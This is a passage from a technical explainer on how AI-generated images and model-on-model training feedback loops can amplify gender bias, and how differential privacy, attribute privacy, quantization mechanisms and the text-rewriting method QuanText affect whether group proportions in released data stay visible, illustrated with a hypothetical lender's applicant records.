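In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,881 participants in the United States for three studies with a simulated image generator. Most participants selected prompts for 12 jobs, six stereotypically male, such as physicist, and six stereotypically female, such as nurse. They saw four pictures for each job, all made with Stable Diffusion XL, and the researchers controlled how many showed women. A comparison group saw only objects, such as books. Everyone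 then took an implicit association test, which measures how closely people link men with brilliance by timing how fast they sort words. The table gives the average scores, where higher scores mean a stronger link.

| Pictures for each job | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the stereotypical sex | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of the stereotypical sex, one chosen at random | 0.15 | – | – |
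| Two men and two women | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All of the opposite sex | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures at all | – | 0.18 | – |

Stereotypical pictures did not strengthen the link. Pictures that reversed the stereotype halved it in the first study. But in the second study, people who saw reversed pictures differed significantly only from those who saw no pictures (p = 0.049), not from those who saw objects. The third study found no effect. Averaged over all three studies, reversed pictures lowered the score by about 0.04 compared with objects, while individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.35.

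Stereotypical pictures may still be harmful. Participants saw 48 pictures of workers in a few minutes, after a lifetime of seeing similar ones, so the pictures may have added little to what they had already learned. Sim and colleagues also found that more frequent users of image generators expressed more gender bias when asked directly, but this correlation could have many explanations.

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024), participants looked at six pictures of people in one job, such as accountant or tailor, and then estimated what percentage of people in that job in the US are men. Those who had seen six men gave higher estimates than people who had seen no pictures, and those who had seen three men and three women gave lower ones. In a similar experiment on race, six white faces had no significant effect, but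 six faces of different races lowered the estimated share of white workers. The results were about the same whether the researchers described the pictures as AI-generated or as an artist's work.

These results are compatible with those of Sim and colleagues, because someone can revise a guess about the number of male accountants without changing how quickly they associate men with genius. The revised guess may not last, though, since participants gave it immediately after seeing the pictures.

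Research on ordinary image searches also suggests that pictures influence beliefs. *Online images amplify gender bias* reports that people who searched for images of jobs had stronger gender associations than people who searched for text. The average difference across 54 jobs was small, at 0.06, but it was much larger for some jobs. The average rating for "model", where negative numbers mean female, was −0.32 with text and −0.62 with images. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* reports an experiment with 459 people in which searching for images of jobs strengthened age-related gender bias in both beliefs and hiring preferences.

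An older study, *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, limited the effect of lifelong exposure to gender stereotypes by using jobs that few Americans have heard of, such as peruker (wigmaker). Participants saw search results that were either 90% or 50% male. According to Sim and colleagues' summary, people who saw more stereotypical results favoured men more in hiring decisions. A skewed image generator might therefore influence users most on subjects they know little about.

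When Sim and colleagues asked participants to choose a policy for image generators, 44% wanted pictures to match the real shares of men and women in each job, 32% wanted equal numbers, 4% wanted reversed stereotypes and only 1.3% wanted exaggerated differences. Yet Stable Diffusion XL often exaggerated the differences. In 2024, women made up 2% of the software developers it depicted, compared with about 20% of those in the US workforce.

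Users also decide which pictures to publish. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,994 American adults. Participants were more likely to pick a stereotypical image when more of the images on offer were stereotypical. Being aware of the stereotypes did not reduce this tendency if people considered them harmless. Published pictures can end up in the web data that developers use to train the next generator.

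### Training each model on the last one's output

Suppose the lender replaces its 10,000 real applications with 10,000 synthetic ones, trains a new synthesizer on those, and repeats the process. If every synthesizer copies proportions faithfully, the expected share of men stays at 70%. Each generation adds a random error with a standard deviation of just under half a percentage point. Because these errors often cancel out, the typical deviation from 70% after 100 generations is only about 4.6 points.

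Rare groups are much more likely to disappear. If five of the 10,000 records belong to a group, the chance that it vanishes is less than 1% in the next generation but about 42% within ten generations. Once a group has no records left, a faithful synthesizer can't bring it back.

Sharpened sampling is far more damaging. At a temperature of 0.5, when the model chooses the group in one step, each generation squares the ratio of men to women. The ratio begins at 7 to 3, so after k generations it is

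(7/3)^(2^k).

The share of men rises from 70% to 84% and then to 97%. The third table would have about 11 women among its 10,000 applicants, and the fourth would almost certainly have none. The same thing can happen without a temperature setting if the model exaggerates majorities, as the deepest diffusion models did in tests by Hakemi and colleagues.

A balanced dataset gives little protection against sharpening. If either group's share rises by chance from 50% to 50.5%, sharpening roughly doubles the excess over 50% in each generation while that excess is small. After seven generations, about 93% of the records would come from that group.

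Adding real data to each training set can stop this runaway process without fully removing the distortion. Suppose half of each new training set consists of real applications, which are 70% male, and the other half comes from the previous synthesizer at a temperature of 0.5. The share of men in the training set then settles at about 83% instead of approaching 100%, and the synthetic half is about 96% male by that point.

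Classifiers can create a similar loop when their predictions become labels for later training. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

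The researchers then varied label quality. The network reproduced a three-point tilt towards "sad" when the labels were otherwise correct, but answered "sad" every time when the labels were random with the same tilt. As with guessing an applicant's sex, the most accurate strategy without useful clues is always to give the more common answer, even if it is only slightly more common. By the same logic, a lending classifier would exaggerate past disparities most when the application form contains little information about who will repay.

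New participants who saw the network's answers became more biased. They chose "sad" for 49.9% of the groups beforehand and for 61% in the last block of trials, although they gave each answer before seeing the network's answer for that group. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase. Glickman and Sharot report that people also became more biased after seeing images from a widely used image generator.

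*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) examines what happens when a model's outputs become training data for later models. The experiments covered image classification, labelling people's roles in pictures, and text generation. Bias was more stable when a model's outputs behaved like random samples from its training data than when the model always gave its most probable answer. If the lender's classifier approved applicants at random, with the right probabilities, it would on average preserve the 50% and 30% approval rates, but applicants don't want their loans decided by lottery. A classifier with a fixed cutoff can push the rates further apart each time its decisions become training data.

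In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) followed several kinds of loop over many generations and found that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities could all decline, even when the original dataset was unbiased. The sharpening example suggests one way this could happen, since a small chance imbalance is enough to start the process.

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested a less artificial case in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They replaced growing portions of two collections of captioned photographs with images from Stable Diffusion, then trained image-matching and captioning models on the mixtures. Bias did not consistently increase, and on some tasks it fell. They suggest that blurry generated faces and biases already present in the original photographs may have affected the results. Generated images can also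 be less skewed than the photographs they replace.

This experiment covered only one step of the loop, because the generator was never retrained on its own images. A single step can reduce bias if the generator's proportions are more balanced than those of the photographs. Over many steps, the result depends more on whether each new model copies or exaggerates the proportions in its training data, and on how much real data developers keep adding.

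## Why differential privacy leaves group proportions visible

A lender that wants to protect its applicants would probably train its synthesizer with differential privacy. Each applicant's record would then have little influence on the synthetic table, but if about 70% of the applicants were male, the table could still be about 70% male. Noise that barely changes this proportion can badly distort the records of a small group.

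### What the definition promises

Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if one of them contains a single record that the other lacks. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the random choices M makes, not from the data. In the strict version δ is zero, and in the looser version it is a very small allowance for failure. Because D and D′ can swap places, the inequality limits the change in both directions. S can be any set of outputs, including all those that would lead an insurer to reject someone, so including that person's data can't make rejection much more likely.

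Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, illustrates the limits of the guarantee with a smoker called Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms her, but her premiums would have risen even if she had stayed out of the study. Differential privacy aims to prevent only the harm that comes from taking part. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, write that a study should reach the same conclusions whether or not any one person joins. A group proportion, such as "70% of the applicants are men", is one such conclusion, so differential privacy leaves it visible.

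### The arithmetic for a share

The Laplace mechanism, a basic way to satisfy the definition, adds random noise to a number before publishing it. The noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average size, called the scale, is

scale = (largest change that one record can cause) / ε.

One record can change a proportion by at most 1/n. If the number of applications, 10,000, is public, the noise scale at ε = 1 is 1/10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. The lender could publish its 70% with an average error of 0.01 points, and the error would stay below 0.03 points 95% of the time. Even at ε = 0.01, a very strict setting, the average error would be only one point. The error also shrinks as the dataset grows. Gaboardi's lecture slides, *Differential Privacy*, use the example of a disease among a million patients. At ε = 1, its published prevalence would be within 0.0003 points of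 the truth 95% of the time.

When an outsider estimates the proportion of men from a 1,000-row synthetic table, the sampling error averages about 1.2 percentage points, much more than the error from privacy noise. Drawing more rows reduces only the sampling error, because training fixed the privacy noise in the model. However, that noise is too small to hide the proportion of men.

Noise can protect individuals well and still cancel out across the whole dataset, as an older survey technique shows. Suppose each applicant flips a coin before stating their sex. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and let the second coin choose the answer. Each answer is then correct with probability 3/4, which satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be confident about any one applicant, since a quarter of the answers are wrong. But the expected share of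 "man" answers is

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60,

and an outsider who knows the procedure can calculate (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.70. With 10,000 applicants, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for why differential privacy protects aggregate properties only weakly: the noise usually averages zero, so most of it cancels out.

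### What it would take to hide the split

Differential privacy gives some protection to groups. If δ is zero and two datasets differ by k records, applying the definition k times shows that the probability of any output can differ by a factor of at most e^(kε). For a family of four and ε = 0.1, the limit is e^0.4, or about 1.5, so the family is nearly as well hidden as one person. The same rule applies when one person has several records, so someone who applied to the lender five times gets a guarantee of only 5ε if the lender protects applications rather than applicants. In draft guidelines that it finalised in 2025, NIST (2023) recommends protecting everything that a person contributed.

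The rule gives almost no protection to the split. Getting from 70% men to 50% would take 4,000 changes, each removing a man or adding a woman. At ε = 1, the limit is therefore e^4000, a number with more than 1,700 digits.

To bring the limit for these 4,000 changes down to e, the lender would have to set ε = 1/4,000. The noise on a simple count would then have a scale of 4,000. The lender has only 900 approved women, so their count would be meaningless, and so would most other figures in the table. Even then, an outsider guessing whether the split was 50% or 70%, with no other information, could be right up to 73% of the time. Distorting only the figures that reveal the split would make more sense, but that requires a different kind of guarantee.

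### Tests on trained models

The Laplace calculation does not apply directly to a neural network, because a network doesn't output a noisy count. The usual way to train one with differential privacy is to compute how each record would change the parameters, cap the size of that change, and add noise to the total. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) used this method to train models that predict income from census data, then tried to infer the share of women in the training data.

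The attack aimed to determine whether the target model's training data was 50% women or one other share, such as 20%. It used shadow models trained on each kind of data, ran them on the same test records as the target model, and compared which set's predictions were closer to the target's. Averaged over ten alternatives from 0% to 100%, the attack was right 82.5% of the time against models trained without differential privacy.

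Differential privacy made the attack less accurate when only the target model was trained with it, although the attack still worked well when the share it had to distinguish from 50% was much higher or lower. Suri and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell partly because the shadow models were trained without the target's noise. When they trained the shadow models with the same privacy settings, accuracy rose to 86.4% at ε = 1.0 and 91.5% at ε = 0.12, both higher than without differential privacy. An outsider could often match the settings, since organisations that release such models tend to publish their epsilon.

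This does not prove that privacy noise increases leakage. Without differential privacy, the attack extracted as much information as 4.2 real records would provide. The equivalent was 2.9 records at ε = 1.0 and 4.8 at ε = 0.12. All three amounts are small, probably because an income classifier, like a smile detector, can work with little information about the share of women.

Suri and colleagues also found that models which performed their task better tended to leak more about group shares, with a correlation above 0.55. In a classifier for smiling faces, the leak was already large after one pass through the data. It grew with further training, then shrank once the model began to overfit, learning quirks of individual training records instead of general patterns. Overfitting is a poor defence, though, because it makes membership inference easier. Differential privacy has roughly the opposite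 effect, because it limits what a model can learn from any one record but still lets it learn general patterns, including the group shares.

Synthetic tables provide more direct evidence. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* describes a synthesizer that counts each group, adds Laplace noise and uses the noisy counts to set the group shares in its output. This step uses only 1% of the privacy budget, the total ε that all the steps share, but the researchers report that the proportions are well preserved. At a total ε of 1, the noise on each count has a scale of 100. Their training data contained about 390,000 people, so the error in a group's share would be around 0.03 percentage points. On the lender's much smaller dataset, the same method would typically miss the 70% by 0.8 percentage points.

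### Why small groups suffer more

The Laplace mechanism adds the same amount of noise to a count of 20 as to a count of 5,000. If the noise has a scale of 10, the average error is 50% of the small count and 0.2% of the large one. NIST warns that this can magnify existing biases or create new ones, since marginalised groups are often small.

Noise with a scale of 10 can occur at an ordinary epsilon. Many synthesizers measure several tables, such as sex by income and income by decision, and each person appears in all of them, so the tables share the privacy budget. If a synthesizer divides a budget of ε = 1 equally among ten tables, each table gets 0.1, and the noise on its counts has a scale of 10.

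The noise can also shift a group's share systematically. A count can't be negative, so some synthesizers replace negative noisy counts with zero. This removes the downward errors from small counts but keeps the upward ones. With noise of scale b, a true count of c becomes, on average,

c + (b/2) × e^(−c/b).

At a scale of 10, a count of 5,000 gains nothing, but an empty cell gains five imaginary people on average. Suppose the lender's synthesizer sorts applicants into 1,000 combinations of income, occupation and region for each sex, with seven men or three women in each. The expected share of men in the noisy table depends on the scale:

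| Noise scale | Average count, men | Average count, women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 69.8% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 58.6% |
| 100 | 53.6 | 51.5 | 51.0% |

At a noise scale of 10, an outsider who knows the scale and the table's layout can still estimate the true split reasonably well, even though the table seems to conceal it. At a scale of 100, the split is hidden because random error is larger than the remaining difference between men and women, but about nine in ten of the people in the table are imaginary. The extra women don't make the table fairer, because their incomes and occupations are mostly noise.

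### Synthesizers that shrink or widen the gap

Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested three synthesizers on census and hospital records, with epsilon between 0.01 and 100, and found that the direction of the distortion depended on the synthesizer. PrivBayes, a statistical method that adds Laplace noise to tables of counts, made group sizes more equal as epsilon fell. Ganev and colleagues attribute this to replacing negative counts with zero. They call it a Robin Hood effect because small groups gain at the expense of large ones.

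PATE-GAN had the opposite effect, called a Matthew effect. It splits the real data among several discriminators, which vote on whether a sample looks real. Noise added to the votes protects individual records, and the noisy votes train a final discriminator that guides the generator. When one sex made up less than 10% of the census records, or less than 25% of the hospital records, PATE-GAN produced almost no records of that sex, except at the lowest epsilon. Privacy noise is not the only cause, because when handwritten eights were cut to a tenth of their usual count, PATE-GAN produced none even with the noise switched off.

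The third method, DP-WGAN, is a GAN trained with updates that are capped in size and have noise added. It roughly preserved the shares of men and women when epsilon was above 0.1. Below that, training used up the privacy budget after a few steps, and the shares looked random.

Classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost accuracy on the larger groups, but generally lost more on the smaller group, whether the synthesizer had produced too many or too few of its members. At ε = 0.1 and below, PATE-GAN's output also contained a connection between sex and income or length of hospital stay, although Ganev and colleagues had balanced their data so that none existed. For the lender, such an error could create an approval gap between men and women even if the lender had treated them identically.

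### Separating privacy noise from other errors

A synthesizer can represent a small group badly for reasons unrelated to privacy. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* separates three kinds of error. Approximation error arises when the synthesizer is too simple for the patterns in a group's data, and sampling error arises when the group has too few records. The third kind, from privacy noise, adds to the other two.

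The researchers first tested these causes on artificial datasets of 40,000 records with two groups. When they cut one group's share from 50% to 10%, every method they tested copied that group less accurately than the other, even without privacy noise. Giving the same group more complicated patterns also disadvantaged it with the simpler methods, and the two disadvantages added up.

The next experiment used US census records of about 490,000 black and white people, with roughly ten white people for every black person. Its measure of error was total variation distance, the smallest fraction of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The table compares one model for everybody with a separate model for each of the four groups, using a synthesizer called AIM. It gives the distance as a percentage, averaged over all pairs of data columns.

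| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ε = 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| One model, no privacy | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Separate models, ε = 1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Separate models, ε = 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Separate models, no privacy | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

When one model covered everybody, the gap between black and white people was even larger without privacy noise, so the noise can't be the main reason for it. The comparison is not exact, because the version without privacy was the researchers' own adaptation of AIM. AIM has to select which relationships between columns to represent, and the researchers suspect that it selects the ones that suit the majority.

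Separate models avoid this problem, which makes the effect of privacy noise easier to see. Going from no privacy to ε = 1 raised the distance by about one point for white men and five for black men. The training data included roughly 18,000 black men, so the noise can harm results for a group that is not small in absolute terms. The synthesizer divides its privacy budget and the group's records among many combinations of values, and some of the resulting counts are low.

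Fitting separate models uses no extra privacy budget, because each person's record goes into only one of them. But each model has to estimate every pattern from its own group's records, including patterns that all the groups share. The paper concludes that separate models are worse than a single one at ε = 1. For AIM, the distances in the table do not support this, but the results for classifiers that predict income do. At ε = 1, training on synthetic instead of real data lowered the AUC for black women by 0.019 with one model and 0.027 with separate models. At ε = 10, the loss was 0.013 with one model and 0.008 with separate models. For two other synthesizers, separate models usually made the losses for black people larger at every epsilon tested, so the lender could not assume that separate models would help women.

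### Which effect dominates at which size

For a count with Laplace noise, the average relative error is 1 divided by the product of ε and the group's size, where ε is the part of the privacy budget spent on that count. The table shows this error for the lender's 10,000 records, before any negative counts are replaced.

| ε for the count | Error in the 70% share of men | Error in a count of 3,000 | Error in a count of 100 | Error in a count of 20 |
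|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 points | 0.03% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 points | 0.3% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1 point | 3% | 100% | 500% |
| 0.001 | 10 points | 33% | 1,000% | 5,000% |

At ε = 1, exposure is the main problem, since even the count for a group of 20 is nearly unchanged. At 0.1 and 0.01, the lender faces both exposure and inaccuracy, because the 70% share is still visible to within about a point while counts for the smallest groups are already unreliable. The noise starts to obscure the split only near 0.001, where it also badly distorts the count of 3,000 women.

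When a group is small enough for differential privacy to hide it, its count is also too noisy to be useful. The guarantee of ε for one person weakens to kε for a group of k people, which is below 1 when k is smaller than 1/ε. In that range, the average noise is larger than the group itself. At ε = 0.01, for example, an outsider could not reliably tell whether the lender had 50 applicants from a particular village or none. A researcher checking whether the lender treated those applicants fairly could not tell either.

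The same epsilon exposes the shares more precisely in a larger dataset, but a group of 20 is no better represented. The table is only a rough guide for synthesizers that measure many overlapping tables, and it does not apply to neural ones such as PATE-GAN, which can lose a group of any size for other reasons. For those, the lender would have to generate some data and compare each group with the original records.

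## Releasing data that hides a chosen proportion

To hide its 70/30 split, the lender has to publish a table with a different split. Suppose it releases 10,000 rows with equal numbers of men and women. The total variation distance between two distributions is also the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. The probability that an applicant is a man is 0.7 in the real table and 0.5 in the released one, so the distance is at least 0.2 regardless of the other columns. This means at least 2,000 of the 10,000 rows have to change.

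The lender can do this in several ways that cost the same 0.2 but do not hide the split equally well.

### Leakage through the other columns

Deleting the sex column does not hide the share of men, r, because an outsider who knows the approval rates for men and women can still calculate it from the overall rate of 44%. Relabelling men as women fails for the same reason. The table compares relabelling 2,000 randomly chosen men with replacing them by 2,000 synthetic women who have the usual approval rate for women.

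| | Real table | Men relabelled | Men replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved men | 3,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Refused men | 3,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Approved women | 900 | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| Refused women | 2,100 | 3,100 | 3,500 |
| Overall approval rate | 44% | 44% | 40% |
| Share of men calculated from that rate | 70% | 70% | 50% |

Only the replacement hides the split from this outsider, because the decisions change along with the sexes.

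The calculation is sensitive to small errors when it uses only one column. It divides by the 20-point gap between the two approval rates, so an error of one point in the overall rate becomes an error of five points in r. An outsider who thought the lender approved 48% of men would estimate r as 78% instead of 70%. But a real table also has columns for income, occupation and so on. Each column that differs between men and women gives another estimate of r, and the outsider can combine these estimates.

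*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) cites several attacks that recovered sensitive properties from models despite attempts to censor those properties. It also gives the example of an insurer whose quotes might reveal how many of its customers are women. In *QuanText*, Wang and colleagues similarly point out that even if a hospital deletes every text about patients with diabetes, the ages of the remaining patients may still indicate how common diabetes was.

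### Attribute privacy

Differential privacy leaves the split visible because it compares datasets that differ by one record. Zhang and colleagues adapted its inequality to protect a fact about a whole column. Let s₁ and s₂ be two such facts, for example "70% of the applicants are men" and "50% of the applicants are men". A procedure M satisfies attribute privacy if, for every pair of facts on the data holder's list, every set S of possible outputs and every distribution θ that might have produced the data,

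P[M(D) ∈ S | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D) ∈ S | s₂, θ] + δ.

With a small ε, the output would look much the same whichever fact was true. The definition is a special case of the Pufferfish framework, in which the data holder must state the secrets, the pairs of secrets that outsiders must not be able to tell apart, and the distributions that could have produced the data.

Dataset attribute privacy protects the share in the file itself. A hospital might want this if everyone knows how common a disease is in the population but not among the hospital's patients. Distributional attribute privacy protects the share in the population that the records came from. A company might want this if its typical customer reveals its marketing strategy. Both assume that the records are independent draws from one distribution. Distributional attribute privacy also assumes that the columns are independent of one another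 once the distribution's parameters are fixed. That assumption fits the lender poorly, because its decisions depend on sex (50% against 30%) even when all its rates are fixed.

For the dataset version, Zhang and colleagues propose adding normally distributed noise to a published statistic. The variance of the noise is

(cΔ/ε)² − V, with c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

where Δ is the most that the statistic's expected value can change when the secret changes, and V is the statistic's natural variance when the secret is fixed. If the result is negative, the data holder can publish the exact statistic. The proof requires the statistic to be normally distributed for any fixed value of the secret, and the guarantee weakens gradually if it is only approximately normal.

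The lender's overall approval rate is 0.3 + 0.2r, so it rises by four points when the share of men rises from 50% to 70%. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, c is about 4.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 19 points, so the lender would be publishing an approval rate of 44%, give or take 19 points. Noise averaging 0.01 points would be enough to protect a single applicant at ε = 1. A statistic unrelated to sex, perhaps the share of applications that arrived on a Monday, would need no noise to hide the proportion of men.

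This method works for one or a few statistics, and a lender could use it to decide which figures are safe to print in an annual report. It does not produce a table of applicants, which would contain thousands of statistics, many of them related to sex.

### Summary statistic privacy and its lower bound

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, measure privacy as the highest probability, over all attack strategies, that an attacker's guess falls within a tolerance t of the true secret. This probability depends on a prior, meaning how likely each possible value of the secret was before the release. They measure distortion as the largest distance the release procedure can put between the real distribution and the released one. For a group share, the appropriate distance is total variation.

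They then proved that nobody can have strong privacy and low distortion together. If no attacker may succeed with a probability above p, then

distortion > (⌈1/p⌉ − 1) × t,

where ⌈1/p⌉ is 1/p rounded up to a whole number. Suppose the lender wants outsiders to come within 2.5 percentage points of the true share at most one time in five, so that p = 0.2 and t = 0.025. The bound is then 4 × 0.025 = 0.1.

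The true shares that could have led to a given release can be covered with guesses spaced 0.05 apart, so that one guess is always within 0.025 of the truth. Each guess is right at most 20% of the time, so there must be at least five. Four guesses would be enough to cover a range of 0.2, so the possible shares must span more than that. The released share is therefore more than 0.1 away from at least one of them.

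The quantization mechanism comes close to this bound. Before looking at the data, the lender divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. It then releases data whose share is the midpoint of the bin containing the true share. With bins 0.25 wide, a true share of 0.7 falls between 0.5 and 0.75, so the lender releases a table that is 62.5% male. Its distance from the real table is 0.075, and no true share would be more than 0.125 from its released value. An outsider who knows the bins learns only that the share is between 50% and 75%. If every share was equally likely beforehand, a guess that counts as correct when it is within 0.025 of the true share covers 0.05 of the 0.25-wide bin, so it succeeds one time in five.

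The table shows how the choice of bin width affects the lender, with the same tolerance and a uniform prior.

| Bin width | Released share of men | Largest possible distortion | Chance of a correct guess | Distortion must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.05 | 50% | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.1 | 25% | 0.075 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.125 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.225 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 5% | 0.475 |

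At a width of 0.2, the middle of the bin happens to be the true share, so the lender would publish 70% and an outsider who took that figure at face value would be right. The guarantee still holds because the 25% already includes such cases and the outsider can't tell when they occur. With a single bin, the lender publishes 50% whatever the true share is, and outsiders learn nothing. A lender that switched to 50% only when its true share was embarrassing would not get this protection, because the switch would reveal something about the share.

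The one-in-five figure applies to a table with two categories. For tables with more categories, Lin and colleagues assume that every possible set of shares is equally likely, and their general bound is looser because it counts cases near the edges of the range as certain wins for the attacker. (Applied to the lender's two categories, it gives 45% instead of 20%.)

The experiments hid averages and quantiles, not group shares. One hid the average traffic of 117,277 Wikipedia pages by adding the same amount to every page's figure, which left the differences between pages intact. The result matched the theoretical limit, whereas adding independent noise to each page's figure barely concealed the average because the noise cancelled out. Group shares can't be adjusted this easily, because the only way to change the share of men is to change which people are in the table.

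Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs a prior, covers one secret at a time, and gives no general limit on what several releases reveal together. A lender could therefore easily reveal more than it intends by publishing a second table with quarter-wide bins that start at 0.1 instead of 0. That table would place the true share of 0.7 between 0.6 and 0.85. Anyone with both tables would know that the share is between 0.6 and 0.75, and their chance of guessing it correctly would rise from one in five to one in three.

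An outsider's prior knowledge can also make the measure misleading. If an outsider already knows that the share of men at lenders of this kind is between 65% and 75%, they can guess it to within 2.5 points half the time. Learning that the share is between 50% and 75% adds nothing, but the measured privacy risk would still be 50%.

### Statistic maximal leakage

A measure proposed by Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024), in *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, avoids this problem by comparing the attacker's chances before and after the release. It applies to secrets with a finite number of possible values, such as a share to the nearest percentage point. The leakage of a procedure is the largest possible value of

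log [P(correct guess after the release) / P(best guess before it)],

over all priors and all attack strategies. If the leakage is log 4, an outsider who had a 2% chance of naming the share beforehand has at most an 8% chance afterwards. The lender doesn't need to know what the outsider believes, because the limit holds for every prior.

Leakage also adds up predictably. Two releases with a leakage of log 4 each have a combined leakage of at most log 16, even if the second depends on the first. Further processing of the released data, such as training a classifier on it, can't increase the leakage. (The journal version, Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026), appeared in July.)

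For the quantization mechanism, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of bins, so four bins can make a correct guess at most four times as likely. This holds only if the rest of the released table reveals nothing more about the true share, which is hard to ensure when the measure allows for every prior. Suppose an outsider believes that lenders with 70% men approve 50% of men and 30% of women, while lenders with 60% men approve 48% and 33%. If the lender changes its share to 62.5% but leaves its real approval rates in the table, those rates reveal the true share. The version of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues analysed therefore takes only the bin from the data and chooses at random among all the distributions that have the released share.

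They compared this with randomized response, the coin-flip technique for surveys, applied here to a whole distribution. The lender would release the true distribution with some probability and otherwise pick one at random. Suppose the table has only a sex column and the secret is the share of men to the nearest percentage point. For a leakage of log 4, randomized response would release the true share about 4% of the time and have a worst-case distortion of about 0.49, compared with about 0.13 for four quarter-wide bins. On the lender's own data, randomized response would move the share by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the bins. Randomized response distorts the share much more because a random share can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while the middle of the bin is always near the true share.

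Wang and colleagues also tested the mechanisms on census records of 48,842 people, with 22,381 different combinations of attributes. The secret was the share of one combination, white men aged 32 with a master's degree. They report that randomized response distorted the data almost twice as much as quantization at most levels of leakage. So large a difference is surprising for a table this size, because their quantization mechanism also picks the released distribution at random, apart from the one hidden share. If all the real records were alike, a random distribution over 22,381 combinations would hardly overlap with them, so the worst-case distortion should be close to 1 for both mechanisms at low leakage.

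The released data were still useful for prediction. In another test, the secret was the gap between the proportions of white and non-white people with high incomes. A classifier trained on the real records to predict high income had an AUC of 0.89. Training on the released data instead lowered the AUC by 0.14 with zero leakage, but barely changed it with a leakage of 2, which allows a correct guess to become about seven times as likely. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the secret having little to do with the prediction task. The random choice may also have done less damage than it seems. It changed how common each combination was, but the combinations came from the real data and already showed which kinds of people had high incomes.

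However, the mechanism depends on a complete list of the combinations that could occur. At a leakage of 4, the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.76 when the list was missing just ten of them.

In the same study, when randomized response was used to give a whole table attribute privacy, the distortion stayed at its maximum of 1 until ε exceeded 44,320, a value so large that the guarantee is meaningless. Wang and colleagues note that their distortion measure considers the worst case and may therefore be too pessimistic. Quantization can't satisfy attribute privacy at any finite ε unless it uses a single bin. With four bins, for example, a true share of 70% never leads to a release of 37.5%, so an outsider who sees 37.5% can rule out 70%.

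### Rewriting text to match a new distribution

The lender can't change the share of men in a collection of letters by editing a column, because signs of an applicant's sex may appear anywhere in a letter and many other details are correlated with it. In September 2026 Wang and colleagues extended quantization to text with QuanText, which uses a language model to rewrite each document. QuanText changes the dataset before release and requires no training. Earlier defences against property inference mainly protect classifiers and require changes to how they are trained.

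The data holder first lists the attributes that the released text should preserve approximately. In the main experiment, these were a tweet's topic, its stance on that topic and its sentiment. QuanText then works in five steps:

1. It uses a similar public dataset to find a simple structure for the attributes, in which each attribute depends on at most one other. In the tweets, stance and sentiment each depend on topic. The structure breaks the joint distribution into parts: one distribution of topics, one of stances for each topic and one of sentiments for each topic.
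2. For each part, it generates a large number of random distributions and keeps γ of them that are far apart. These are the candidates for release.
3. It measures the real distribution for each part in the private data.
4. For each part, it finds the k candidates closest to the real distribution in total variation distance and picks one of them at random. It then draws a target combination of attributes for every document from the chosen distributions.
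5. A language model labels the real documents, and an algorithm matches them with targets so that as few attributes as possible have to change. The language model then extracts useful phrases from each document and rewrites it to fit its target.

For example, QuanText might match a positive tweet about climate change with a negative target on the same topic. It would keep phrases such as "clean energy" and write a negative tweet around them.

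For the lender's letters, suppose sex is the only attribute on the list and the four candidates have 10%, 40%, 65% and 95% men. With k = 1, QuanText always picks 65%, so it would rewrite about 500 men's letters as women's. With k = 2, it chooses at random between 65% and 95%. If it picks 95%, it would rewrite about 2,500 women's letters as men's, and the released letters would be of little use for studying how women apply for loans.

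The ratio γ/k, which the researchers call candidate dilution, controls the trade-off. A lower ratio gives more privacy because the real distribution is harder to infer from the released one.

### How well QuanText worked

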